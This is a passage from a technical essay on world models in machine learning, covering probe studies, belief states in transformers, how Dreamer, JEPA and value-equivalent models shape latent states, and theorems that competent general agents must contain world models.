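Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, dispute the measurement. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the trained network unchanged and used a linear probe, which predicts a known quantity from a weighted sum of the network's activations. On orbits outside the training range, the probe's output correlated with the true force at 0.91. The same kind of probe on the raw inputs reached 0.45, and fine-tuning the whole network gave 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained only one value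 for the star's mass, and fine-tuning had weakened the network's representations of speed and distance.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks on a simulated supernova that they predicted badly. The linear probe reached a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true energy, but full fine-tuning reached 0.71 because it trained the network to predict the energy.

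These results don't refute Vafa and colleagues. The linear probe's average error for the force was still about 25%, and a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues chose to test extrapolation partly because many different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations.

The right test for a designer depends on how the objective will use the network. If the objective is a fixed readout of the activations, the information only has to be present. If the designer fine-tunes the network on examples of good and bad outcomes, how the network extrapolates also matters, and it may apply a different rule to each new group of cases.

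### Belief states

When data come from a known hidden process, researchers can calculate what an ideal predictor has to keep track of. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer's belief state is the list of probabilities of the hidden states, given the tokens so far. Let η be the current belief state, and let T_x be the table of probabilities for emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state. After token x, the new belief state is

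η′ = η T_x / (the sum of the entries of η T_x)

which is Bayes' rule.

Suppose a process repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and a new random bit. An observer who doesn't know the starting position and sees "01" can infer that the random bit comes next. After "10", the last 0 could be either the random bit or the fixed 0. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either "01" or "10", but only after "01" is the token after that certain to be 0, so a good predictor has to distinguish the two histories.

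In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on such processes and found belief states in them. For a process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal, and a linear readout of the activations reproduced it. Another process emits two random bits and then a bit that records whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many with the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that distance is meaningful here because two contexts with nearby belief states must lead to similar predictions about the future.

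The Othello networks, by contrast, seemed to lose distinctions that didn't affect the next move. Both findings could hold if a network keeps such distinctions in some layers, where a probe can find them, but relies on them less when it extrapolates after fine-tuning. The final layer can drop information that isn't needed to predict the next token, and Shai and colleagues found the 36 belief states only by combining the activations of all layers.

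Large language models also form belief states about processes that appear only in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, chosen because language models predict them well. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the representation of a belief state with that of an unrelated one made predictions much worse, so the models do use these representations. The models' outputs were less accurate than the probes might suggest. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as is possible from only the last three to five letters.

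Evidence from ordinary text is weaker. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports that a model trained on documents influenced by an eight-state hidden variable had a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief state. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which searches pretrained language models for belief states, warns that a group of features can have the right shape without representing a mixture of hidden states.

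None of these methods can show whether a network represents the tosses behind the screen. As long as nobody presses the button, the ideal belief about each hidden toss is an 11% chance of heads, whatever the camera records. A probe can fit that constant perfectly in any network, even one that contains no information about the hidden tosses.

### Three ways to train a model for planning

In a world model for control, an encoder turns observations into a latent state, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A planner can then compare sequences of actions without trying them in the world. An objective can refer only to what the latent state contains, and this depends on the training signal.

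Models in the Dreamer line learn to reconstruct the full observation. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dreamer 4 encodes each video frame into a latent state from which it can rebuild the frame, without using actions or rewards at that stage. Anything visible can therefore enter the latent state, but details that affect few pixels contribute little to the training signal. The designer usually states the goal as a reward, which the model learns to predict from the latent state. *HarmonyDream* (2023) warns that learning to model observations can crowd out learning to model rewards. A 64-by-64-pixel color image has 12,288 values to reconstruct, while the reward is a single value.

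Yann LeCun's joint-embedding architecture, JEPA, predicts only the embedding of the next observation, which is the list of numbers the encoder computes from it. The embedding can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. An encoder that gave every observation the same embedding would make prediction trivial, so training also needs a term that keeps embeddings informative, as *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) explains. A goal for such a model is usually a cost in embedding space (*VJEPA* (2026)), for example the distance between the predicted embedding and the embedding of a picture of the desired result.

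V-JEPA 2, which learns from internet video and then from a modest amount of robot data, can plan in this way to handle objects without training on the specific task. According to *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), its drawback is that it has to search over action sequences while the robot is operating. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports evidence that prediction, more than reconstruction, makes the latent states of video models informative about actions. It also points out that joint-embedding models produce no readable images, so a designer can't look at a predicted outcome to check whether anything is missing.

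A value-equivalent model keeps only the information needed to predict rewards. In the ideal case, two histories can share a latent state if every policy leads to the same expected rewards after both. The latent state can omit much and still support optimal planning for the training reward, but any new goal that depends on a discarded distinction requires retraining.

All three approaches define the goal on observations, latent variables or both, but they rule out different goals:

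| Training signal | What the latent state may drop | Usual form of the goal | A goal it may rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing observations | Details that affect few pixels | A reward predicted from the latent state | One about a small object |
| Predicting embeddings | Details that are unpredictable | Distance to a desired embedding | One about a random event |
| Predicting rewards and values | Anything that doesn't affect the reward | The training reward | One that depends on anything else |

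### A warning lamp

Suppose a robot arm sorts parts on a table under a camera that records 64 by 64 grayscale images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A warning lamp fills one pixel. The lamp is on when a technician in another room is touching the machine's wiring, and the arm should stop when it is on. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the lamp is on in half of all frames, at random, and is unrelated to anything else in view.

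With reconstruction, if the latent state omits the lamp, the decoder outputs a gray value of 0.5 for it, which adds 0.25 to the squared error of the frame. Getting the overall brightness wrong by 0.01 adds 0.0001 for each of 4,096 pixels, or about 0.41. If the latent state has room for only one of the two, training will favor the brightness. A larger latent state, or a lamp that fills more pixels, would let the model keep the lamp.

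Making the lamp larger may not lead a joint-embedding model to encode it, because a larger lamp is just as unpredictable. Suppose the training rule gives every coordinate of the embedding a variance of 1. The best prediction for a coordinate that records the lamp is its average, so the expected squared error equals the variance, which is 1. A coordinate for the arm's position might have an error of 0.05. Training will therefore fill the embedding with predictable features first. If it leaves out the lamp, pictures with the lamp on and off have the same embedding, so no distance between embeddings can express the goal of stopping.

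A value-equivalent model trained only to sort parts drops the lamp, however large the lamp is. But if the training reward also penalizes moving the arm while the lamp is on, the model has to keep the lamp's current state, even though it can't predict the next one. So a goal can refer to something unpredictable if the training reward already includes that goal. The other two approaches would be more likely to keep the lamp if its changes preceded something visible, such as the appearance of a technician's hand. The hand would be similar to the second record that makes a quantity a natural latent.

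### Removing distractions

Most research on noise in control instead tries to keep irrelevant changes, such as a moving background, out of the latent state. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) reviews several methods. One, TIA, trains a task model and a distractor model and uses a mask to assign each pixel to one of them. This works for distractions that occupy their own pixels but not for a shaky camera, which changes the whole image. DreamerPro doesn't reconstruct images, but reward doesn't influence its representation, so it can't distinguish the details the task needs from those it doesn't.

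Denoised MDPs divide information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward, and keep what meets both conditions. The robot can't control the lamp, but the lamp determines whether moving the arm is penalized, so a correct decomposition must keep it with the controllable information. Ignoring something uncontrollable, such as bad weather, is harmless if it changes the reward by the same amount whatever the agent does.

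Separating relevant from irrelevant information has also been difficult in practice. The 2024 review reports that Denoised MDPs performed only moderately with distractions and varied more between runs. *HarmonyDream* also found low performance and suggests two causes. The first is that the reward signal may be too weak to guide the separation. The second is that the original experiments added noise only to irrelevant things, whereas the later benchmark also changed the colors of the robot's body and the floor, which are relevant to the task.

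*CausalDreamer* labels information without deleting it. It leaves Dreamer 4's encoder unchanged and sorts the latent state into four groups by controllability and relevance to reward. On tasks without distractions, this raised the normalized score by 14%, to 0.199. Changes to the background showed up separately from the groups relevant to reward. Because the method keeps the groups that are irrelevant to reward, a designer could in principle state a new goal about them. But it can't restore information the encoder has already lost.

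### Planning with an unfaithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested one model of each kind on three simple simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and reaching with a jointed arm. DreamerV3 reconstructs observations and predicts rewards. TD-MPC2 predicts rewards and values, and also its own latent states, but doesn't reconstruct observations. LeWM is a joint-embedding model that learns without rewards and uses a separate planner.

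The researchers gave each model a sequence of actions and had it predict its latent state several steps ahead. They compared this prediction with the latent state that the encoder computed from what actually happened. On the cart task, TD-MPC2's predictions over ten steps had an R² of 0.97 when the model received exact positions and velocities, but only 0.30 when it received camera images. Its controller solved the task with both kinds of input.

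With images as input, TD-MPC2 performed much worse on the pendulum and the cart when researchers removed the parts that predict rewards and values and choose actions, and planned with the dynamics model alone. The removed parts had been compensating for the poor dynamics model. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward did not correlate across tasks with the accuracy of predictions 30 steps ahead.

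LeWM can't compensate in this way. On the cart task, its ten-step predictions from images had an R² of 0.97, but it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it was given exact states. Swinging up the pole requires planning further ahead than the model could predict reliably.

Velocity was the main quantity the models failed to recover from images. A single frame doesn't show it, so the encoder has to infer it from several. Supplying the true velocities raised the R² of TD-MPC2's ten-step predictions from 0.30 to 0.81. With these models, a designer could state a goal about the angle of the pole more reliably than a speed limit for the cart.

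In another test, the researchers kept all the information but changed its form by passing the exact state through a reversible scrambling function with up to three layers. LeWM solved the cart task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three. In theory, a simple reversible recoding hardly changes the structure function, but trained networks aren't similarly robust to it. Random noise can't explain these failures either, because the tasks were deterministic and had no distractions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the failures as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model, and leave open how far they extend to harder environments.

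### What competence at many goals implies

An agent with one task can succeed with a poor world model, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals needs a good one. The proof assumes that the agent fully observes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of steps to complete, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of steps. The agent is competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

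The proof works out P from the agent's choices. Suppose one of the actions tosses the coin from the log. The agent gets a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- Start with action a, then get at most k heads in 500 tosses.
- Start with action b, then get more than k heads in 500 tosses.

Nothing the agent does can change the coin's bias, so it should choose the more likely result. An optimal agent starts with b if k is well below 55, which is 11% of 500, and with a if k is well above it. The value of k at which the agent switches, divided by 500, is therefore an estimate of P. In general, the error of the estimate is at most

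√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each toss takes two steps, so a goal with an initial choice and 500 tosses has depth 1,001. The error for an optimal agent is then at most 0.014.

The procedure needs only the agent's choices, so it works for any architecture. Richens and colleagues tested it in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results, because their choices can be optimal without revealing anything about P. The theorem is still stronger than Conant and Ashby's claim about regulators, which Richens and colleagues note would count a policy of always taking the same action as a model.

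The theorem guarantees that an agent knows probabilities, but not particular events. An agent can know that the coin lands heads 11% of the time without remembering any individual toss. The theorem also allows the agent to ignore rare events. If an action causes an accident once in 10,000 times, the error bound for an optimal agent and goals of depth 1,001 is about 0.00045, more than four times the accident's probability. The agent could therefore act as if the accident never happens and still stay within the bound.

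The range of goals also matters, because the proof uses goals that mention the states involved to test each probability. If the lamp affects nothing else and every goal is about sorting parts, an agent that ignores the lamp performs just as well, however deep the goals are. A designer can therefore use the theorem to conclude that the agent's model includes some detail only if the agent is already competent at goals that depend on it. Even then, the information may be spread through the policy, as it may be in TD-MPC2, with no variable that an objective could refer to.

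*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't fully observe their environment, provided that δ is below one half. For deterministic agents with full observation, it shows that choices between just two sequences are enough and that the error can shrink faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

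The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent needs the right probabilities to choose the right first action, but it can then act at random and may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

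In the coin example, an agent competent at goals about the number of hidden heads must therefore encode the bias of the hidden coin. But the camera can't show whether the agent has achieved such a goal, so somebody would have to look behind the screen to reward or test this competence.
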